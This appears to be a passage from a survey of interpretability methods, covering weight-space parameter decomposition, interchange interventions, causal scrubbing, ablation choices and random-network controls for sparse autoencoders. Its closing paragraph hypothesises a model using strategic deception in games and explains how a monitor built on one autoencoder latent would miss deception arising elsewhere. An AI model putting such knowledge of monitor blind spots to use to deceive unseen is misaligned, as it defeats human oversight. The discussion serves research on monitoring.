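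*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a complete small language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on the stochastic version but also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

### Rank-one subcomponents

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ.

Each term uᵢvᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent. It outputs uᵢ scaled by the dot product of its input with vᵢ. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ always add up exactly to the original weight matrix. Training pushes Δ toward zero.

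A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows for superposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a version of the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. The matrix that compresses the features splits into five subcomponents, one per feature, and so does the matrix that recovers them. The matrix between them, which leaves every vector unchanged, splits into only two subcomponents, and the network needs both on every input. This agrees with Bushnaq's criterion for faithfulness, under which a layer that treats all its features alike should not be split by feature.

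### Causal importance and masks

To decide which subcomponents an input needs, VPD trains a separate transformer, the causal importance function. It reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a number g between 0 and 1 for every token. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that an experimenter should be able to remove it without changing the model's output. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

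m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.3, the mask can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 1. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0. Ideally, the model would give its original output for every possible choice of r.

Removing all the seemingly unneeded subcomponents together and checking the output once can miss subcomponents that matter. Suppose two subcomponents contribute +5 and −5 to the same quantity. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the quantity by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

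The stricter rule also prevents some kinds of feature splitting. For example, a decomposition of a matrix that leaves vectors in a plane unchanged could include twelve subcomponents, each of which reads and writes one of twelve evenly spaced directions in that plane. For an input along one of those directions, the matching subcomponent produces the right output by itself, so the decomposition could label the other eleven unimportant. But if those eleven stay on and Δ is off, the output is six times too long. At the extreme, a decomposition could contain a separate component for every training input, each reproducing the right answer on its own input. Such a decomposition could be constructed without looking inside the network, yet it would pass the test of removing everything else at once.

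Bushnaq and colleagues want explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents accounts for one input and another set accounts for a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. This is guaranteed if the subcomponents that an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination without changing the output on that input.

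### The five losses

Nobody can test every combination of several thousand subcomponents, so training relies on a sample. It draws some values of r at random and adjusts others, step by step, to make the output as wrong as possible. Random masks alone are not enough. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only on them could do worse than random guessing under masks chosen to cause damage. The full training loss has five terms:

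| Term | Quantity it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | 0.5 |
| adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the most damaging masks found | 0.5 |
| importance | the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| frequency | how often the model needs each subcomponent, with an extra charge for frequent ones | 0.0001 |
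| remainder | the squared size of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A small exponent makes the sum approximate the number of subcomponents needed for an input.

The frequency term is there because a rank-one subcomponent isn't necessarily simple. In some decompositions, a single subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when its input pointed along v and the other when it pointed the opposite way. The importance term doesn't favor separating them, because it counts 1,000 uses whether the model needs one subcomponent on 1,000 tokens or two subcomponents on 500 tokens each. The frequency term does favor separating them, because its penalty for n uses is n log₂(1 + n), which comes to about 9,970 for the single subcomponent and 8,970 for the pair.

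### Results on a small language model

The target model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues gave its 24 weight matrices a total of 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of these at each position in the text. The table shows its loss, and the share of pretraining compute recovered, with Δ removed and different subcomponents kept:

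| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all | 2.72 | 82% |
| random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% shows only that Δ is small, because keeping every subcomponent leaves the weights nearly unchanged. The 12% is a better test of the explanation, because it uses only the subcomponents that the method identifies as necessary. It is close to the 10% reported for an SAE on GPT-4, but the comparison is rough at best, because the models are very different and that SAE replaced the activations at a single layer, while VPD reduced all 24 matrices at once. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that they could easily have improved the 12% by training for it directly, but that this would not have shown that the decomposition captured more of the model's computation.

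VPD also applies to attention layers, which MLP transcoders do not cover. An attention layer has several heads, each of which compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which earlier tokens it reads from. In the model's second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together directed several heads toward recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to those tokens, while ablating most others had little effect. A researcher who studied the heads one at a time could have missed that they shared this mechanism.

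### How much robustness to demand

The decomposition was much less reliable under adversarial masks. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8, so removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents makes the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing.

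Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, however. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms add a little noise that normally cancels out. For example, 50 unneeded subcomponents might each add 0.1 to some quantity while another 50 each subtract 0.1. Under random masks, the total is typically about 0.3 away from zero, but removing only the 50 that subtract shifts it by 5. A test that allowed such selective removal could force the decomposition to count all 100 as important, even though the model hardly uses them.

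Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition with masks that are the same for every passage in a batch. Noise that lines up on one passage is unlikely to line up on the others, so widespread damage suggests a systematic flaw. In this test, 128 passages shared the same masks, so it is hard to attribute the failure after 160 steps to accidental noise alone. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the decomposition less robust than it should be, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals researchers would actually perform and on what inputs.

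### Comparison with transcoders

VPD raised the model's loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity when each method was trained in its usual way. This comparison favored VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train on the output of each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better. In one such comparison, replacing all four MLPs raised the loss by about 0.23 with the transcoders and about 0.42 with VPD.

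Those transcoders had trained on activations from the original model. When they received activations altered by the transcoders in earlier layers, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. When transcoders trained on altered activations received original ones, it rose by 1.6 to 2.2. VPD's increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. This suggests that transcoders trained together learn to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs. However, VPD had an advantage in this test because its random masks had already exposed it to many mixtures of altered and unaltered layers.

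Bushnaq and colleagues also tested for feature splitting by giving VPD between half and four times as many subcomponents as in the main experiment. The number of live subcomponents, under a somewhat different definition of "live", stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD, unlike a transcoder, does not just use all the subcomponents it is given.

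They then looked for splits directly, by counting the parts of a small decomposition that matched more than one part of a larger one. A match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. By this measure, 57% of transcoder latents and 2.7% of VPD subcomponents were split. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it appears, because many subcomponents probably had no match at all and so couldn't count as split. Even between VPD runs of the same size with different random starts, the closest output direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48.

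The same comparison gave 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders and 0.44 for those trained on the final output. So VPD finds about the same number of subcomponents each time, but not always the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, but incomplete training could also explain some of the disagreement.

### Targeted decomposition

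Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts the model needs for a chosen set of inputs. On these target inputs, the subcomponents are trained to reproduce the model's output even when Δ is removed in ways chosen to damage that output. On all other text, Δ stays fully on and contains everything the model does not need for the target inputs.

Training on the target inputs alone would not work, because it leaves the subcomponents unconstrained in directions those inputs never use. Vigouroux and Sharkey showed this with two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". A decomposition trained only on these prompts reproduced the completions, but removing its subcomponents disrupted the model's output on unrelated text.

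One decomposition of the four-layer model targeted CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of these alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on other languages.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's most convincing experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. They picked two pairs of subcomponents, each with one subcomponent specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas", and swapped the output directions within each pair, adjusting for strength. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimized for such swaps, and these were the only two pairs they tried. This is strong evidence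 that these subcomponents carry the two associations, though short memorized phrases are an easy case.

Bushnaq and colleagues had less success when they changed the output direction of a subcomponent for emoticons so that the four-layer model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

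Both versions of the method can miss redundant mechanisms. If two mechanisms can each produce the right output without the other, the loss is lower when only one is marked as important. Removing that one to erase a fact would leave the model able to produce the fact using the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in either of two attention layers, and the targeted decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved. They also found preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition misses mechanisms.

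### A test on larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD and their own method on one weight matrix from each of three models. They showed a language model four passages on which one component was active and one passage on which a different component was active, then asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

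| Model | VPD | Method of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 22% | 57% |

Ignoring importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, raised VPD's score on GPT-2 to 53% but left the other two at 22% and 26%. Cao and colleagues also deleted the VPD subcomponents that seemed to have the greatest effect on a chosen SAE latent. The resulting changes were no more concentrated on that latent than when they deleted random subcomponents.

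These results cast doubt on whether VPD works on larger models, but they aren't conclusive. Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights on all three models, while Bushnaq and colleagues say the method usually needs tuning for each new model. However, a version that adjusted its sparsity automatically did no better, so the sparsity setting alone probably doesn't explain the poor results.

The higher scores also do not show that the rival method is more faithful. That method ties each component to a latent in an SAE and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output. The components do not have to add up to the original weights or be removable in every combination. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements to a transcoder for GPT-2, its score on the odd-one-out test fell from 54% to 45% with the first and to 18% with the second. If this holds generally, researchers may have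 to trade some readability for faithfulness.

### Whether researchers still choose the scale

Extra capacity does not produce extra subcomponents, so the size of the decomposition is not an explicit cutoff on detail the way an SAE's dictionary size is. Other settings still affect the level of detail, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe the weight on the importance term as one of the most sensitive. If that weight is too high, the decomposition drops parts the model needs, and if it is too low, every input seems to need too many parts.

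The frequency term raises a subtler difficulty. Return to a model that represents Einstein as s + e₁ and Turing as s + e₂, where s is a direction that scientists share and all three directions are perpendicular and of length one. Suppose a weight matrix contains a general mechanism that reads s. One could replace it with two subcomponents that write the same output but read

v₁ = ½(s + e₁ − e₂) and v₂ = ½(s − e₁ + e₂).

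These add up to s, so the weights stay the same. The first gives 1 for Einstein and 0 for Turing, and the second does the reverse. The first can therefore be removed, fully or partly, whenever Turing appears, and the second whenever Einstein appears. The split satisfies every requirement exactly, and the frequency term favors it because each subcomponent is needed for fewer tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD avoids feature splitting in principle, but requiring subcomponents to be removable in every combination does not prevent this case. The frequency term cannot distinguish a subcomponent that has two roles from one that has the same role in two contexts. The data do limit such splits. If the text often mentions scientists in general, so that the activation is just s, the model needs both subcomponents and the split increases the loss. A real model also has far more kinds of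 input than dimensions, so it cannot give each kind its own subcomponent without interference. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the number of live subcomponents did not grow with capacity in any model they decomposed. But they also say that setting the weight on the frequency term too low produces fewer subcomponents with more mixed roles, so the number does depend on that weight.

Rank one is a fixed choice of unit. A mechanism that rotates a plane needs two subcomponents, and their individual directions are arbitrary because only their sum matters. To recover such mechanisms, VPD can group subcomponents into full components by minimizing

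Σ nᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, nᵢ is how many tokens need group i, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The researcher chooses α. With about 10,000 groups and two equally common subcomponents, α = 1 merges the pair if each appears on more than about 13% of the tokens that need the other. At α = 10, the threshold is about 60%. This is an explicit cutoff, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully. They rarely used the groups in their analyses because the subcomponents were usually readable without them.

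The choice of data also affects the decomposition. For the two Python prompts, the targeted decomposition of the four-layer model produced 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same prompts. If several subcomponents always act together at constant strengths on the target data, training can merge them into one. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore recommend choosing target data that separate the mechanisms of interest. Even the full training data may not be varied enough. One commenter in the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expected the method to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

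Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and that rank and frequency are only stand-ins. They propose replacing the nearly all-or-nothing importance values with a cutoff for each subcomponent, which would determine when to drop it as the description gets shorter. A researcher could then read one decomposition at several levels of detail, from a rough summary to a full account of the model's performance. The researcher would still choose where to stop, but the order in which details disappeared would depend on their effect on the model's output.

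## Testing explanations by intervention

Researchers can test any of these decompositions by intervening on the network. The most direct way is the interchange intervention, or activation patching, which sets part of the network to the value it would have had on a different input.

### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, work through a task with two pairs of shapes, where the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed explanation is that the network decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two decisions. One test of it goes as follows:

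1. Run the network on a base input, such as (triangle, triangle, triangle, square). Only the first pair matches, so the output is "false".
2. Run it on a source input whose first pair does not match, such as (square, triangle, triangle, triangle).
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the neurons that supposedly hold the first decision with their values from the source.
4. Make the same change in the explanation. Both decisions are now "no match", so it predicts "true".

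The explanation passes if the network also switches to "true", even though the correct answer for the base input is still "false". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the explanation agree. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 ways to swap one decision and 531,441 ways to swap both from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the explanation's steps, and it agreed with the explanation on every swap. For a large model, researchers can test only a sample of the swaps.

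In the earlier addition example, the model computes (a + b) + c, while the explanation adds b and c first. If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the correct explanation has an accuracy of 100% and the wrong one 6.7%, because the wrong one matches the model only when a − c is the same in both inputs. But if a equaled c in every test input, the wrong explanation would also score 100%.

The researcher also has to know what to overwrite. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, two on-off variables reach the next layer rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries some of both. Suppose both variables are on in the base input and only the second is on in the source. Replacing the first neuron's value with its value from the source puts the layer in a state equivalent to 0.12 for the first variable and 0.68 for the second, which no input produces. If the researcher instead undoes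 the rotation, swaps the first variable, and reapplies the rotation, the first variable switches off and the second stays on. A method called distributed alignment search looks for a suitable rotation by training an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them. It found one for a network trained on the shapes task, even though the algorithm was not apparent from the network's weights.

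### Causal abstraction and scale

An explanation is a causal abstraction of a network if it correctly predicts the effects of all such interventions on the parts it describes. Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to relate the network's variables to the explanation's: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values that the explanation does not distinguish. In the shapes task, the explanation merges four neurons into one variable for each pair, and merges their many possible activations into two values, "match" and "no match".

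These operations are all forms of coarse-graining, so causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a coarse description to be correct. If the description ignores a variable that matters, or merges values that the network treats differently, some of its predictions will be wrong. Interchange interventions can therefore detect when a tool misses one of the model's scales.

Intervention tests are less good at detecting unnecessary detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit counts as a faithful interpretation of itself. Descriptions at many levels of detail between the full circuit and a bare input–output rule can also be valid. For example, bubble sort repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbors that are out of order. Geiger and colleagues describe it in terms of single comparisons, whole passes, or only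 the unsorted and sorted lists.

One way to look for excess detail is to merge more values and repeat the test. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson makes the bird peck is misleading, because scarlet would too. Similarly, if a description with one value for all physicists predicts the result of every swap as well as one with separate values for Einstein and Goeppert-Mayer, the model doesn't use the difference between them, at least for the outputs under test.

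Causal abstraction also has a graded version for inexact explanations. For example, a coarse description of addition might round both numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding them. The result differs from the true sum, rounded down the same way, by 10 whenever the last digits carry, which happens 45% of the time. The average error is therefore 4.5 and the maximum is 10. As *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes, the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. It also doesn't supply candidate algorithms, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong ones may miss structure that is there.

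### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the explanation usually predicts that the output will change. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, proposed a test using only swaps that should make no difference. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, part C doesn't matter, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher may replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is above 3 in both. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is above 3, and C's from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, with randomly chosen inputs, and works backwards through the network so that each replacement is itself made of swapped parts. If the hypothesis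 is right, the average loss should stay the same.

Saying that a part of a network "doesn't matter" usually means that it carries no information about the task. The network may still depend on the part's activations staying in their usual range, in which case setting them to zero would disrupt the network. The replacements therefore come from other real inputs, which keeps the activations in that range and removes only their connection with the current input.

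Redwood Research tested a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The hypothesis was that three attention heads pass information to the output. Adding an account of how two of them work gave a score of 88%, where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. Adding an account of the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, with up to 51 different inputs feeding into one run. A hypothesis that every detail matters permits no swaps and scores 100%, so a higher score doesn't mean a better explanation when two hypotheses differ in detail.

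The method helped correct a popular account of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. In the simple account, a head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. This account recovered only 35% of the performance, while a revised version that lets the head compare three consecutive tokens and includes several more pathways recovered 86%. One author later said they did not know what such numbers mean, and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

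False hypotheses can also pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the method cannot distinguish a part of the network that detects one from a part that detects the other. Swaps can even improve performance by accident. For example, two perfectly correlated sources of noise, each with a variance of 1, have a combined variance of 4, but swaps that make them independent reduce it to 2. A hypothesis that ignores the correlation then looks better than it is.

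*practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on small computations with known answers. The method worked well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. The correct order had a loss of zero, and the loss rose as the claimed order became more wrong. Shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2. But the method failed on a program that adds several numbers, the last of which is either 1 or −1, and always returns a result that is 2 too high. It gave a score of 100% to the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number. Swapping that number leaves the error at 2 half the time, lowers it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 the remaining quarter, so the average error is still 2.

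Comparing the outputs for each input would expose this, since half of the outputs change by 2. A member of the Redwood team replied that this comparison also penalizes an explanation for leaving out harmless random noise. Another remedy is to search for the permitted swaps that do the most damage, much as parameter decomposition does with masks.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

In 2024, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* listed six choices in testing a circuit by ablation: how finely to divide the model; whether to overwrite components, connections or whole paths; what values to insert; at which tokens to insert them; whether to destroy or restore information; and whether to intervene inside or outside the circuit. Seven earlier papers had each used a different combination.

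Some of these choices change what the experiment tests. Suppose a model should complete a prompt about John and Mary with "Mary". If the researcher replaces the activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar prompts, those averages still contain the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. If the researcher replaces them with zeros, the circuit also has to supply the information that a name comes next. The same circuit could pass the first test and fail the second, and both results would be correct.

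The scoring formula can also give strange results. A common formula divides the circuit's preference for the right answer over a wrong one by the full model's preference, so a perfect match scores 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores from 0.07 to 3.48 for circuits that process ambiguous sentences. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts of the model that reduce the preference for the right answer, so a very high score is also a sign that the circuit is missing relevant parts.

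The circuit for the John and Mary task consists of connections, but the researchers who found it tested it by overwriting whole attention heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters by testing circuits both by component and by connection on five models from the Pythia family. If a circuit includes 3 of a head's 100 outgoing connections, testing by component keeps all 100, while testing by connection keeps only those 3. Circuits appeared up to 85 percentage points more accurate when tested by component.

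*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark that gives different methods the same test. It scores proposed locations for an algorithm's variables by interchange intervention accuracy, and it compares methods for finding circuits. But its rankings may not carry over to other settings. A gradient-based method with the best average result on the benchmark belongs to a family that did badly in Makou and colleagues' experiments. In models above 160 million parameters, that family's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the original accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a method that removes connections one at a time recovered 79–99%.

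### Swaps that open an unused pathway

*Position* (2026) identifies unstated assumptions in interpretability research, including that patching does not activate a dormant circuit. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described how swapping a single direction can violate this assumption.

Suppose one neuron is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular nouns, but no later layer uses it. A second neuron is 0 on every normal input, although changing it would affect later layers. Neither neuron affects how the model handles plurals. A researcher takes the activations for a singular noun, (−1, 0), and replaces their component along the diagonal between the two neurons with the component from a plural noun, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The second neuron is now active and the output changes, as though the model stored grammatical number along the diagonal.

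An obvious check is to swap only the part of the direction that later layers read. Here that is the second neuron, which is 0 in both inputs, so the effect disappears. But according to a published reply to Makelov and colleagues, their criterion could also reject good explanations. Suppose two neurons hold f + g and f − g, and the model outputs the first. With f = 1 and g = 0, the neurons are (1, 1). With f = −1 and g = 2, they are (1, −3). Swapping f from the second input into the first gives (−1, −1) and an output of −1, as the explanation predicts. Swapping only the first neuron leaves the output unchanged, because that neuron is 1 in both cases, so the check would reject a correct explanation.

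An intervention gives better evidence about a model's normal behavior if the altered state also occurs naturally. The second model is in the state (−1, −1) whenever f is −1 and g is 0. The state (0, 1) never occurs naturally in the first model, so the model's response to it is little evidence of how it normally behaves.

### Many explanations that pass

Several explanations may pass the same test even if every swap is harmless. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many different circuits inside it reproduced its outputs without error, and individual circuits had several valid readings as sequences of logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate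 algorithms and tested them on the network with interchange interventions. Both algorithms reached 100% accuracy, each at several locations in the network.

These explanations conflict with one another. Méloux and colleagues held the behavior and the type of description fixed, so the differences do not come from describing one mechanism in more or less detail. Perfect scores on these tests therefore do not guarantee a unique explanation, though other tests might rule out some of them.

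Redundancy is one source of the problem, and a further test can sometimes resolve it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a model with two parallel pathways, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the behavior. A circuit containing only A passes the usual test, and so does one containing only B. But removing only A from the full model leaves the behavior intact, which contradicts the claim that the model relies on A alone. Removing only B rules out the other circuit in the same way, which leaves the explanation that either pathway is sufficient.

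Makou and colleagues looked for non-uniqueness in five pretrained language models. The models had to complete a repeated sequence, predicting D after seeing A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits, three per condition from each model. Circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger, which could suggest that the models have a separate mechanism for them.

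But connections found for one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and swapping activations between bands did not disrupt the copying. Repeated extractions within a single band also gave different circuits. The search removes connections one at a time, so when two routes are interchangeable, small differences in the data can decide which one it keeps. Makou and colleagues confirmed that their method could detect separate mechanisms in transformers trained to use two different rules. They did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

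Although the list of connections was unstable, the computation it implemented was stable. A description that names individual connections may therefore be finer than the model's own organization, even if it passes every test, while a coarser description of the copying mechanism could be stable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise suggests that coarser causal descriptions could absorb some redundancy. Coarser descriptions will not remove every ambiguity, since the logic-gate algorithms in Méloux and colleagues' experiments were already coarse.

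Ambiguity may also vary with the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of reported groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A circuit found on an easy question may therefore be more distinctive than one the same method finds on a hard question.

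### The map between the network and the explanation

Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible nonlinear map from activations to an algorithm's variables can align even untrained language models with that algorithm. Such a map can perform computation that the network itself has not performed.

In the model that adds a and b first, an earlier layer holds only (a, b, c). A researcher who believes that the model adds b and c first could describe this layer by the numbers (b + c, a, b). No information is lost, because c is the first number minus the third. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the description is (5, 1, 2). Replacing the 5 with 50, the value of b + c for the source input (10, 20, 30), gives (50, 1, 2), which translates back to (1, 2, 48). The model adds these up to 51, as the false explanation predicts, even though the layer has not added anything. The map from the layer to the researcher's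 description computed b + c, and translating back changed c to fit the new sum.

With enough flexibility, the same trick works for almost any algorithm, as long as the layer still has a different activation for every input. It fails once the network has discarded information the algorithm needs. For example, b + c cannot be computed from a layer that holds only a + b and c, so the false explanation would fail there.

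The usual remedy is to restrict the map. A rotation cannot compute whether two shapes match, so if the match appears after a rotation, the network probably computed it. The restriction has to suit the task, and a rotation would not help with the addition example because b + c is a direction in the space of (a, b, c), which a rotation can isolate. Geiger and colleagues do not want to restrict the theory to linear maps, since a network could have features that only a nonlinear map can recover, and a strict rule could then reject a correct explanation. Allowing more maps, however, could mean accepting a false explanation.

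Another option is to count the complexity of the map as part of the explanation. If a simple algorithm needs an elaborate map, the two together may be no simpler than the network. Researchers would still have to agree on a measure of complexity. Testing the map on inputs not used to fit it can expose memorization, but a map that has learned to perform the task itself would still pass.

### What a pass or a failure shows

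A failed test is only evidence against everything the test assumed. An algorithm may be right although the researcher looked for it in the wrong place, and a swap may have put the network in an abnormal state. A pass has different gaps for each test:

| Test | A failure suggests | A pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| overwriting everything outside a circuit | the circuit lacks something needed under that ablation | whether other circuits would also pass |
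| interchange intervention | the algorithm, its location or the map is wrong | whether another algorithm would also pass, and whether the map did the work |
| causal scrubbing | the explanation ignores a difference that affects performance | whether errors canceled out, and how each step works internally |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes two common overstatements: that a circuit which reproduces a behavior is *the* circuit for it, and that a mechanism which works on the tested prompts works in general. New inputs can check the second claim and sometimes help with the first. For positive numbers, "x is greater than y" and "1/x is less than 1/y" are always both true or both false, so scrubbing that treats the comparison as a single step cannot tell which one a network computes. With x = 2 and y = −1, only the first is true. *Small foundational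 puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues similarly against causal abstraction, showing that an abstraction can be formally valid on a limited range of inputs but make false predictions on a wider one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. A researcher could instead accept any explanation that makes it possible to predict or change a model's behavior. That standard is easier to apply, but current tools do not necessarily meet it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

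## Testing explanations against random and known-answer controls

If meaningless explanations score almost as well as faithful ones, a high score is only weak evidence of faithfulness. Suppose 90% of faithful explanations and 85% of meaningless ones pass a test. Passing then raises the odds that an explanation is faithful by only about 6%. To find out how easy a test is to pass, researchers run it on a control, such as an explanation of a network with random weights. They can also try their tools on data or networks whose parts they already know.

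This kind of check became well known through saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. The classifier could no longer recognize anything, yet the maps from some methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed. But in 2023, Binder and colleagues showed that randomizing only the upper layers leaves strong activations from lower layers likely to influence the output, so even a good map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative maps can pass the test easily.

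### Randomizing the network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated each latent. For the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and randomized versions. The scores fell almost to chance in another control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

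A random network has learned nothing, but it can pass on structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z says how active each one is. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which is a sparse sum with the same activities and different directions. An SAE could find a latent for the word "Paris" in such a network, and the latent would be easy to describe, but it would show only that "Paris" occurs in the text. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random MLP can even make its inputs look sparser than they were.

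They did find one measure that separated the models, the spread of a typical latent's activity across distinct tokens. This spread increased in later layers of trained models, while in randomized models most latents continued to respond to one or a few tokens. They claim only that average description scores cannot show whether SAEs find more in a trained model than in a random one, not that SAEs find nothing more. According to *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to how the pipeline generates and scores descriptions.

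The result may also be specific to language, where a concept such as "serendipitous" is both meaningful and rare. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the input. An earlier chess experiment found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

### Structure in the data

An SAE could also describe the data instead of the model when the model is fully trained. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features*, a forum post, gives the hypothetical example of an SAE trained on text that includes Wikipedia, using the activations of a language model that never saw Wikipedia during training. The SAE would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax because doing so helps to compress the activations, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to dedicate a direction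 to that syntax. Training the SAE on the model's own training data would not fully solve the problem, since a concept can be common in that data without the model using it.

This could matter for monitoring. In another example from the post, an SAE trained on a model's activations during strategy games finds a latent for strategic deception. But the model uses a broader feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those games happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor built on the latent would miss deception that arises from the broader feature in other situations.

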